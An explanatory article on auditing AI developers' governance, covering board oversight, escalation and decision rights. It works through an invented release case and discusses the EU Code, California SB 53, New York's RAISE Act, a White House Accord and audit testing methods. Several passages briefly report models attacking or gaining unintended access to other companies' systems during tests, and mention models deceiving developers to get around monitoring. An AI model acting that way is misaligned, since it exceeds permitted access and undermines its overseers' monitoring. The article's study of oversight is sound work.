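# Governance audits of AI developers: testing board oversight, escalation and decision rights

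## What a governance audit examines

A governance audit of an AI developer independently examines who makes the company's safety decisions, how warnings reach those people, and how the board oversees them. The auditor mostly reads company records and interviews staff, whereas most AI safety testing involves questioning or attacking a model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Few full governance audits are public. Outsiders learn how AI developers govern themselves mostly from the companies' own documents, incident reports, and outside reviews of limited scope.

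### A release decision

Suppose a developer has announced that it will release a new model in ten days. Its safety team, which tests models for dangerous abilities and builds defences against misuse, finds a fault in the filter for questions about biological weapons. Some questions get through when testers reword them. Fixing the filter would take six weeks. The head of product considers the remaining risk small, and a competitor has just released a similar model. Someone must decide whether the launch goes ahead.

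According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board of an ordinary corporation selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. So the safety team works for managers who are also responsible for revenue, and the directors learn about the filter only if somebody tells them.

Many developers have tried to settle such questions in advance with a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. For the faulty filter, the relevant part is the release gate, a point at which the model may not proceed until named conditions hold and a named person or body approves. *Evaluating AI Providers'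 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of outside ratings, quotes one developer's rule that if the required level of safeguards "cannot be achieved, then the model's deployment must be restricted". The raters gave that framework 75% for its go/no-go rules, 90% for its management-level risk committee, and 0% for naming a person responsible for each risk. That company would have a fairly clear rule for dealing with the filter and a committee to apply it, but its framework makes nobody answerable for the biological risk in particular. The raters scored only the document, not how the committee behaves ten days before a launch.

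An auditor reviewing the case later would look for the decision right, the recognised authority to take, block or reverse this decision. The auditor would also trace the escalation pathway, the route by which the safety team's finding reached someone with authority to act on it. If the chief executive released the model against the safety team's recommendation, that was an override, and it matters whether the directors heard of it before or after the launch. Some boards assign oversight of safety decisions to a group of directors called a board safety committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 showed a committee of two: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

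People with formal authority over a decision may be unable to enforce it, which an organisation chart does not show. The board of OpenAI had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that within four days a staff revolt and pressure from investors had brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target.

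### Model, system and governance audits

Auditors can examine other parts of the release besides the decision itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels.

A model-level audit examines the behaviour of the model and its immediate safeguards. Here it would establish how often the filter fails under attack and whether the safety team's tests reflect what the model can do. No other level gives such direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But the evidence becomes outdated quickly, because users keep inventing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and the work needs scarce specialists. Even a perfect filter would not stop a thief who copied the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model.

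System-level audits cover the technical and organisational safeguards around the model: access controls, logging, misuse monitoring and incident response. An auditor could find out whether the company would notice a customer who had got past the filter, and whether staff could block that customer's access. Auditors can borrow much of the method from ordinary IT and security auditing. They cannot learn from a system-level audit how often jailbreaks succeed, or whether releasing the model was a reasonable decision given what it can do.

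At the governance level the aim is to verify that the right people take the right decisions with the right information. Gomez and colleagues include board oversight, release decisions, escalation, compliance with the safety framework and the honesty of the company's public disclosures. They rate the three levels, and a combination of them, like this:

| Audit level | How fast findings lose value | Cost to the company | Friction with releases |
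|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Slowly | High | Medium |

Governance audits are the cheapest type of audit because they use established methods and need little specialised tooling. Auditors rely on interviews, documents such as meeting minutes, and walkthroughs, in which staff take them through a process step by step. This work doesn't require anyone to rerun tests or delay a model. The findings also stay relevant for longer because companies change their decision-makers less often than their models.

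These ratings are the authors' judgements and are not based on cost data, and I would not rely heavily on the last point. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's doubling of its workforce, to 1,300 by 2025, as the kind of change that can disrupt processes and reporting lines well before the next annual audit. Low friction also describes only the audit while it is under way. An auditor who finds that the wrong person approved the release may well delay it.

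The bigger weakness is that a governance audit can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through known software vulnerabilities that its staff had not patched. An auditor who read only the policies might have found little wrong. In the release case, an auditor could confirm that the proper executive had carefully weighed the safety team's report and never discover that the report understated the filter's failures. Governance evidence therefore needs checking against evidence from the other two levels.

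### What an auditor can conclude

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, defines a control in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. If the framework requires the head of safety to sign before a release, that signature is a control, and auditors judge it in two ways.

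*Design effectiveness* is whether the control would do its job if people followed it. A gate that lets the head of product choose which test the filter must pass has a design fault, even if everyone follows it. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people follow the control in practice and it works. If the head of safety signed two days after the launch, the rule was sound but people didn't follow it. Auditors may be able to judge the design from policies and procedures alone, but to judge the operation they need records of what happened and accounts from the people who were there.

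How firmly the auditor can state a conclusion depends on the evidence. *Reasonable assurance* is the higher degree of confidence, short of certainty. An auditor who had seen the test results and the dated approvals, and had interviewed the people involved, might give it on whether the gate held. *Limited assurance* is the lower degree, and the most the auditor could give after seeing only the written policy and management's summary. Gomez and colleagues expect an audit report to give reasonable assurance as a rule, and limited assurance where the company restricts access. They also describe rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which give limited assurance on a problem that cannot wait for the annual plan.

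The profession does not use these terms consistently. The Institute of Internal Auditors' glossary allows for both degrees, while IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2025) states that internal auditing uses neither term and that every conclusion needs sufficient and reliable information behind it. The list of what the auditor saw is more useful to a reader of an audit report than the label.

The last distinction is between compliance and adequacy. A *compliance review* checks whether a company follows its safety framework, for example whether a filter passed the required test and the right person signed off. An *adequacy review* assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough, for example whether a filter that passed that test would keep the risk of helping a weapon-maker acceptably low. A company with an undemanding framework can do well on compliance and badly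 on adequacy. Homewood and colleagues use the word "review" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance, and "compliance audit" usually refers to legal duties. A compliance review can form part of a governance audit, which also covers matters the framework may leave out, such as what the directors knew.

### Internal audit and the board

Directors can do little of this checking themselves. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. Homewood and colleagues write that directors and senior managers, like the public, may be unable to see whether staff follow the framework.

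Large organisations use internal audit, a function inside the company that tests its governance and controls and reports to the board. The discipline goes back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this function from other audits that a company carries out in-house. A safety team that checks a colleague's evaluation does useful work, but it is not internal audit in this sense because it answers to management.

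The Institute's Three Lines Model is a common way to divide the roles. The first line makes the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line provides expertise and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, sits outside the core operations and gives the board independent assurance about the other two. In the release case, the research and product teams belong to the first line and the safety team is closest to the second, though the boundary can blur at an AI developer, where safety staff also build parts of the model. Internal audit would not rule on the filter. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer reports the size of the risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

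Internal audit works only if management cannot silence the auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect in January 2025. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* notes that they added a part on the board's duties towards internal audit. The standards have the chief audit executive, who heads the function, report directly to the board. The board authorises that person's appointment and removal, and makes time for meetings without senior management present. The chief audit executive often also reports to a manager for administrative purposes. The Institute considers the chief executive the best choice, because this gives the auditor enough standing to challenge other executives.

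At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the internal audit function is still independent, and must report any incident that may have impaired its independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives examples such as managers withholding records or access to staff, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the work becomes impossible. If a chief executive kept the auditors away from the safety team until after a launch, the chief audit executive would have to report this to the board, which would consider whether to intervene.

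The standards also bar auditors from checking their own work. If a chief audit executive temporarily runs another activity, such as the design of a new release process, only an independent third party may audit it during that period and for twelve months afterwards. A young company that needs one person to fill several roles will find this awkward. However, the standards are a profession's rules for its own practice, and they don't require AI developers to have an internal audit function.

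### How the idea reached AI developers

Schuett brought internal audit into the debate about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Based on public information, he found none that seemed to have an internal audit function. His argument for having one is largely about incentives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause if their safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may end up treating the assessment as a formality. To check for this, internal auditors could sit in on the meetings, interview the participants and read the documents.

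Schuett acknowledges several problems with internal audit. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and few people know both auditing and AI. He also expects delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit function could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessments. Whether such a delay would have been a drawback depends on how serious the flaws were.

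The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has since taken a similar approach. Developers that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and ensure that the results reach the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment, so internal audit is one of several ways to comply. Developers' practices had changed less by the end of 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that developers were paying for outside tests of particular model capabilities and for security certificates, but found little evidence of assurance over governance as a whole or over compliance with safety frameworks.

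*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) calls for AI laboratories to publish a governance map and a register of decisions, which would give auditors more evidence to examine. It argues that such records show how a company governs itself while giving competitors little information about what its models can do.

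## The rules and promises auditors measure against

An auditor can establish that the head of product approved a release, but needs a standard to judge whether that was a fault. Auditors call these standards criteria. For AI developers, they come from laws, voluntary agreements that companies have signed, and the companies' own safety frameworks. The most detailed criteria on governance are in a European code, which is voluntary but tied to a binding law.

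### Commitment 8 of the European Code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, because the failure or misuse of such a model could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. These duties are broad, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet them. Companies that choose not to sign the Code may show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For those that do sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

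The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so an auditor could hold Meta only to the Act, not to the Code's text.

Commitment 8 deals with who in the company answers for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full, along with a statement in which the drafters say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. Signatories must define four responsibilities and divide them between the board, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. A company may do this in whatever way suits its structure. But if it adopts the following arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, the Code presumes that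 it has met the requirement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Owning the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or head of product, and the managers below them |
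| Supporting and monitoring this work, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assuring the board that the risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or relevant sub-committee, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent |

Smaller companies get lighter versions. A single director can hold the oversight role, for example.

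Under this arrangement the head of product could own the risk from the faulty biological filter, because product work creates it. A different executive would have to monitor that risk, and a third person would have to tell the board whether the monitoring was adequate. Commitment 8 doesn't cover what happens if the head of product and the monitoring executive disagree ten days before the launch, so the auditor has to check the company's own decision rules.

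The Code accepts an equivalent to internal audit, so a missing internal audit function is not a breach in itself. But it gives an auditor reason to ask what the company does instead, and whether the board gets any assurance from people who don't own the risks.

Signatories must ensure that the board and executives oversee the resources available to everyone with these responsibilities: staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. A chief risk officer who cannot see the safety team's test results lacks access to information, however large the budget. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same safety team because this definition gives them no staffing level or share of computing power to check.

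The final part of Commitment 8, on risk culture, is the hardest to audit. Signatories must promote a culture in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The Code lists possible signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. An auditor can check most of these, but the Code presents them as examples, so a company could dispute a finding that rested on one poor survey result.

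Other parts of the Code are easier to audit. A company must finish approving its safety framework, under its own governance procedures, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and an auditor can compare those two dates. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it, and list any departures and the reasons for them. The company may judge itself leniently, but the assessment leaves a dated statement that a later auditor can compare with emails and minutes.

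Samwald and colleagues also have signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, so that they can show the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, that they followed the Code. Signatories needn't keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. An auditor who arrives before then may find the records of a decision scattered across chat messages and meeting notes.

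### How far Europe has enforced it

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is whichever sum is higher.

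The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then run its own evaluation of a model.

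The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their models attacked other companies' systems during tests. A request for information does not establish a breach.

The subjects Mondaq lists do not include the division of responsibility inside a company, though a question about monitoring might lead to one about who receives the results. Nothing public so far shows how the AI Office would judge, for example, a company whose head of research is also its chief risk officer, so an auditor has to interpret Commitment 8 without any rulings for guidance.

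It is also uncertain how much of a company's testing the Act covers. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during the test phase, but would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the European market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reported the remark, companies will probably contest this reading. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. An auditor could therefore hold a signatory to that promise during internal testing, even if the Commission did not apply the Act there.

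### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main governance duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out these processes.

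The law leaves the choice of practices to the company. It doesn't require a board committee, a separate risk officer or an outside audit. A developer could probably satisfy this part by writing that the chief executive decides after hearing from the safety team, but it must then follow the procedure it publishes. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise thus becomes an enforceable criterion, which helps the auditor but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

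California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also protects staff who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel.

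New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it into line with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks there too, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York allows much less time for reporting an incident:

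| Rule | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
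| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident (for the 24 hours, the danger) |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The last column matters most to a governance auditor. The Code does not define whose awareness counts as the company's. If an engineer notices a breach on Monday and the legal department hears of it on Friday, the company might date its awareness from Friday and consider its report on time. New York's wording allows a similar argument over when the company "determined" something. An auditor should therefore record when an employee first noticed the problem, as well as the date on the official report.

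The faulty filter from the release case would trigger none of these deadlines, because the safety team found the fault before anyone was harmed. Incident rules cover what a company must tell the authorities after something has gone wrong, so they give an auditor very little basis for judging whether an internal warning reached the right person beforehand.

Other states have gone further on audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions Illinois's safety audits and California laws, signed in autumn 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

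### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia), along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The one-page text commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits.

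The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The Accord singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents of this last kind. Auditors can use the Accord to check which subjects the controls cover, but it sets no threshold for when a control is good enough.

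Each company also needs an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds, which Business Standard describes as an internal feedback loop. The job resembles internal audit, but the Accord does not appear to require the team to be independent of management, as the Institute of Internal Auditors would, so a safety team that reports to the head of research might qualify.

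The third layer is an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Because either is allowed, one company could meet the commitment by hiring specialists to attack its models, and another by hiring an accounting firm to inspect its procedures. This layer is narrower than a governance audit because it covers only how well controls over models work. The commitment doesn't require anyone to examine whether the right executive approved a release, or whether that executive overrode the safety team.

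Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes this as potentially significant because it takes safety out of the technology department and puts it before directors who oversee management. But the Accord doesn't specify how the committee should operate or what it must do about a serious finding.

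The commitments are voluntary. No agency supervises them, and the Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text says it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

It also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and imposes no duty to publish the results, as National Law Review points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the text plainly leaves this gap.

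The European Code counts an outside party as independent only if it has no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The Accord's signatories could adopt a similar definition, since they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring caution that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

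The Accord set no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. Its list of companies named SpaceX, xAI's parent, in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

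A company could hire an auditor in December but have no minimum standards for the auditor to measure against until the end of January, and the company would write those standards itself. Stan (2026) noted on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

The White House statement, as CNA reported it, does not name an auditor or a committee at any of the six companies, and it was unclear in early December whether any of them had publicly named either for this purpose. A company that already had a suitable committee, such as the two-member one KSL described at Anthropic, could meet the January target by adding the Accord to that committee's agenda.

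### Turning a vague duty into questions

"Ensure that issues are remediated" is a typical governance requirement. Everyone can agree to it, and nobody can say exactly when a committee has failed. An auditor has to replace it with questions that the evidence can answer. Suppose the external evaluator had found the fault in the biological filter shortly before the launch. The auditor could ask:

1. Did the board committee receive the finding before the company released the model?
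2. Do the committee's minutes name a person responsible for the repair and a date for completing it?
3. Did someone outside the team that made the repair retest the filter and report the result to the committee?

Each question has a yes or no answer. A "no" to the first means the committee had no chance to influence the release, however thoroughly it discussed the filter afterwards. A "no" to the third means the committee relied on the word of the people who did the work.

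None of these questions is in the Accord. A company could fairly object that it never promised an outside retest of every repair, and another auditor might accept a retest by the same team for a minor fault. The auditor and the committee should therefore agree on the questions before the work starts, when neither knows which answers will be embarrassing. If management alone chooses the questions, it can leave out the ones it expects to fail.

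Three "yes" answers do not rule out a bad decision. The committee could have learned of the fault in time, followed the repair closely and still let the model ship with the old filter, because the Accord does not require it to stop a release.

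## How auditors test whether a rule is followed

Once the auditor and the committee have agreed on the questions, the auditor has to find evidence for the answers. There is no standard method for this at AI developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the lack of standardised external audits as one reason outsiders have done so little to assess compliance with safety frameworks. Auditors can borrow from financial auditing, because checking that a manager approved a payment before the money left the bank is much like checking that a manager approved a model before it was deployed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has detailed standards for testing a company's controls, though they don't bind anyone who audits a safety framework.

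The release with the faulty biological filter can serve as a worked example, in which every name, date and document is invented. Under the one relevant rule in the developer's framework, the head of safety must confirm in writing before a release that the safeguards meet the required level. Only the chief executive may override this step, and she must do so in writing and tell the board safety committee before the launch. The safety team reported the fault on 4 May, the model launched on 14 May, and the repaired filter went live on 15 June. An internal auditor starts work in July.

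### Scope and criteria

The scope sets the decisions, period and parts of the company that the auditor will examine. Here it covers every model release in the twelve months to 30 June. An audit of only "major" releases would leave out small models, and the company would probably decide which releases counted as major.

A company can also limit the kind of conclusion an auditor may reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's framework as restricting outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that scope, the auditor could report that a signature was missing but not that the filter was too weak to ship. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge and to set their own criteria in addition to the company's.

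The invented rule is easy to use as a criterion because it names a person, an action and a deadline. Many real commitments are vaguer. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. The company would comply with this whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state the conditions under which they will consult experts, so that a reviewer can check whether they did so when those conditions were met.

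They also describe three ways to measure compliance with a framework. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. The company can instead translate its commitments into specific controls. Or it can describe five levels of maturity for each process, from improvised to optimised, and set a target level, often the third, at which staff consistently follow a fully defined process.

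Controls are the closest of the three to ordinary auditing. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case (the company's argument that the model is safe enough) remains accurate after deployment. The five controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats, and the reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. Checking whether a control is implemented is far easier than checking whether the objective is met. But a company could designate two monitors who never open the safety case, and the control would still be marked as implemented, so the auditor also has to test whether the monitors do their job.

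Some commitments may be too vague even for this. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* (2025), auditors who lack adequate criteria must work with the board or senior management to define them. Homewood and colleagues also allow the reviewer to report that nobody can determine whether the company complied. I think auditors should report this more readily than companies would like, because guessing in the company's favor would hide the fault in the framework.

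### Four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for such a review into four kinds, and Gomez and colleagues apply the same scheme to internal audit:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Use in the invented case | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Shows who was supposed to approve the release | A reliable picture of who is formally responsible |
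| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, approval emails | Shows how the approval step should work, and when the head of safety signed | The means to judge whether the steps could achieve what the policy promises |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, walkthroughs | Shows what people did when the fault came up | The means to tell whether staff follow the steps |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, model weights | Shows how often the filter failed and when the model went live | Direct evidence about the model and the systems around it |

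Auditors can collect organisation charts and policies easily and with little security risk, but these documents mostly show what the company intended. Auditors can learn how people behaved from interviews, incident records and messages. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing had documented procedures but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

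Gomez and colleagues consider technical evidence less important for governance audits than for the other levels. That seems right for model weights, which are also the most dangerous thing to share. But the launch time in the invented case comes from a system log, and without it the auditor would have to take the company's word for whether the signature came before the launch. Developers have ways to give auditors secure access to sensitive material.

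The four categories overlap in practice. Both papers classify board minutes as structural, although good minutes also record what the directors did. Homewood and colleagues classify internal incident reports as procedural evidence, while Gomez and colleagues classify incident records as operational. For the auditor, a document's category matters less than who wrote it, when, and for which readers.

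In the invented case, the minutes of the 8 May release meeting recorded "no blocking safety issues". An hour after the meeting, the head of safety wrote to a colleague that he still recommended waiting for the repair. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who finds such a conflict to do the extra work needed to resolve it. The auditor could interview the other attendees and compare the final minutes with earlier drafts. The message isn't necessarily the better evidence, because the head of safety may have given way in the meeting and regretted it afterwards.

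Evidence of conduct can also be unreliable. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer, especially if everyone gains from a launch, and that they may move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record. People may also behave differently while an auditor is watching. So the auditor needs several kinds of evidence about the same event, preferably including some created before people knew about the audit.

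### Following one release from start to finish

Before testing anything, the auditor maps the release process, which has six steps in the invented company. The safety team tests the model, reports to the head of safety, and presents the results at a release meeting. The head of safety confirms in writing that the safeguards are good enough. A release manager publishes the model, and the board safety committee receives a summary. At each step, the auditor asks how an unsafe model could get through and which control should prevent it.

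PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of financial controls, directs auditors to test the controls that matter for their conclusion, which here are the written confirmation and the override procedure. They may skip duplicate controls unless the duplication is part of the protection. If the company claimed that two separate teams checked every biological safeguard, the auditor would have to test both checks.

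The auditor then traces one real case through the map. In a financial audit, this means following a single transaction from its origin into the company's accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. For the filter, it means following the case from the tester's first report to the point when customers could use the model. At each important step, the auditor asks the person who does the work what the rule requires and compares the answer with the record.

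The PCAOB also tells auditors to ask questions that go beyond the single case. In the invented audit, the release manager opens the screen he uses to publish models, where the box for the safety approval accepts the word "pending". The auditor asks what he does when the approval hasn't arrived by launch day, and he says he goes ahead unless somebody objects. The policy doesn't mention this practice. His answer reveals a fault in the design of the control and suggests that other releases may have gone out without approval.

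The confirmation for the May release is dated 16 May, two days after the launch. The head of safety says that the release manager asked him to complete the file, and that he took his signature to mean only that he knew about the release. The chief executive tells the auditor that she listened to both sides on 8 May and decided to go ahead. She had the authority to do that, but she wrote nothing down, and the board committee first heard of the fault on 20 May.

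The chief executive's account may well be true, but *AS 2201* does not allow auditors to conclude from interviews alone that a control worked. The auditor can report that she remembers making the decision and that nobody followed the override procedure.

### Testing the controls

The PCAOB ranks four types of test by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently to see if the result is the same.

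An approval shows why the ranking matters. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that a signature on a review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review was effective. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate problems. Suppose one of the other approvals in the invented company came four minutes after a 60-page test report arrived. The head of safety may have read a draft the week before, so the auditor should ask to see it. To re-perform the approval, the auditor would compare the original test results with the standard in the framework and see whether they support the same decision. Most auditors would need help from a technical specialist for that.

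Auditors generally need less evidence to show that a control fails than to show that it works. The launch log and the late signature are enough to show that the company broke its rule in May. The auditor would need to examine many more releases to conclude that the rule normally works.

Gomez and colleagues propose control tests for each stage of a model's life. In one test, the auditor looks for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision about development or deployment. The auditor should ask for the plan from before the change, because a year later people could easily describe a launch delayed by a server shortage as a safety delay.

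A company with no such cases is harder to judge. Its models may never have come near a threshold, the thresholds may be too high for any model to reach, or staff may have ignored the framework. Comparing old test results with the thresholds would help to tell these explanations apart.

In another test from Gomez and colleagues, the auditor reads unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to check whether any deployment went ahead despite dissent or documented, unresolved safety concerns. Such a deployment does not prove a breach, because someone with the authority to decide may have considered the concern and rejected it for good reasons. The auditor then has to establish who decided, what they knew, and whether they followed the procedure for an override.

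The minutes may also be incomplete. In the invented case, they contain no sign of dissent, so an auditor who searched only the minutes would pass the May release. The auditor should also trace each serious concern in the safety team's reports forward to a decision. Auditors can use the same records to measure how long warnings took to reach a decision-maker in real incidents.

Two more of the proposed tests concern release decisions. The first compares deployments with the numerical limits in the company's risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk the board will accept. Safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few developers may have suitable limits. The second uses a cryptographic check to confirm that the deployed model is the version the safety team evaluated. If engineers changed the model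 after the evaluation, a sign-off given on time may apply to a model that the company never released.

### How many decisions to examine

Some decisions happen thousands of times a year. Suppose that staff need a manager's approval for each request to use an unreleased model, and that 5% of these requests went through without it. The chance that one randomly chosen request followed the rule is 0.95, so the chance that a random sample of n requests contains no violations is 0.95^n. In general, if a share p of the decisions breaks the rule, the chance that the sample contains no violations is (1 − p)^n.

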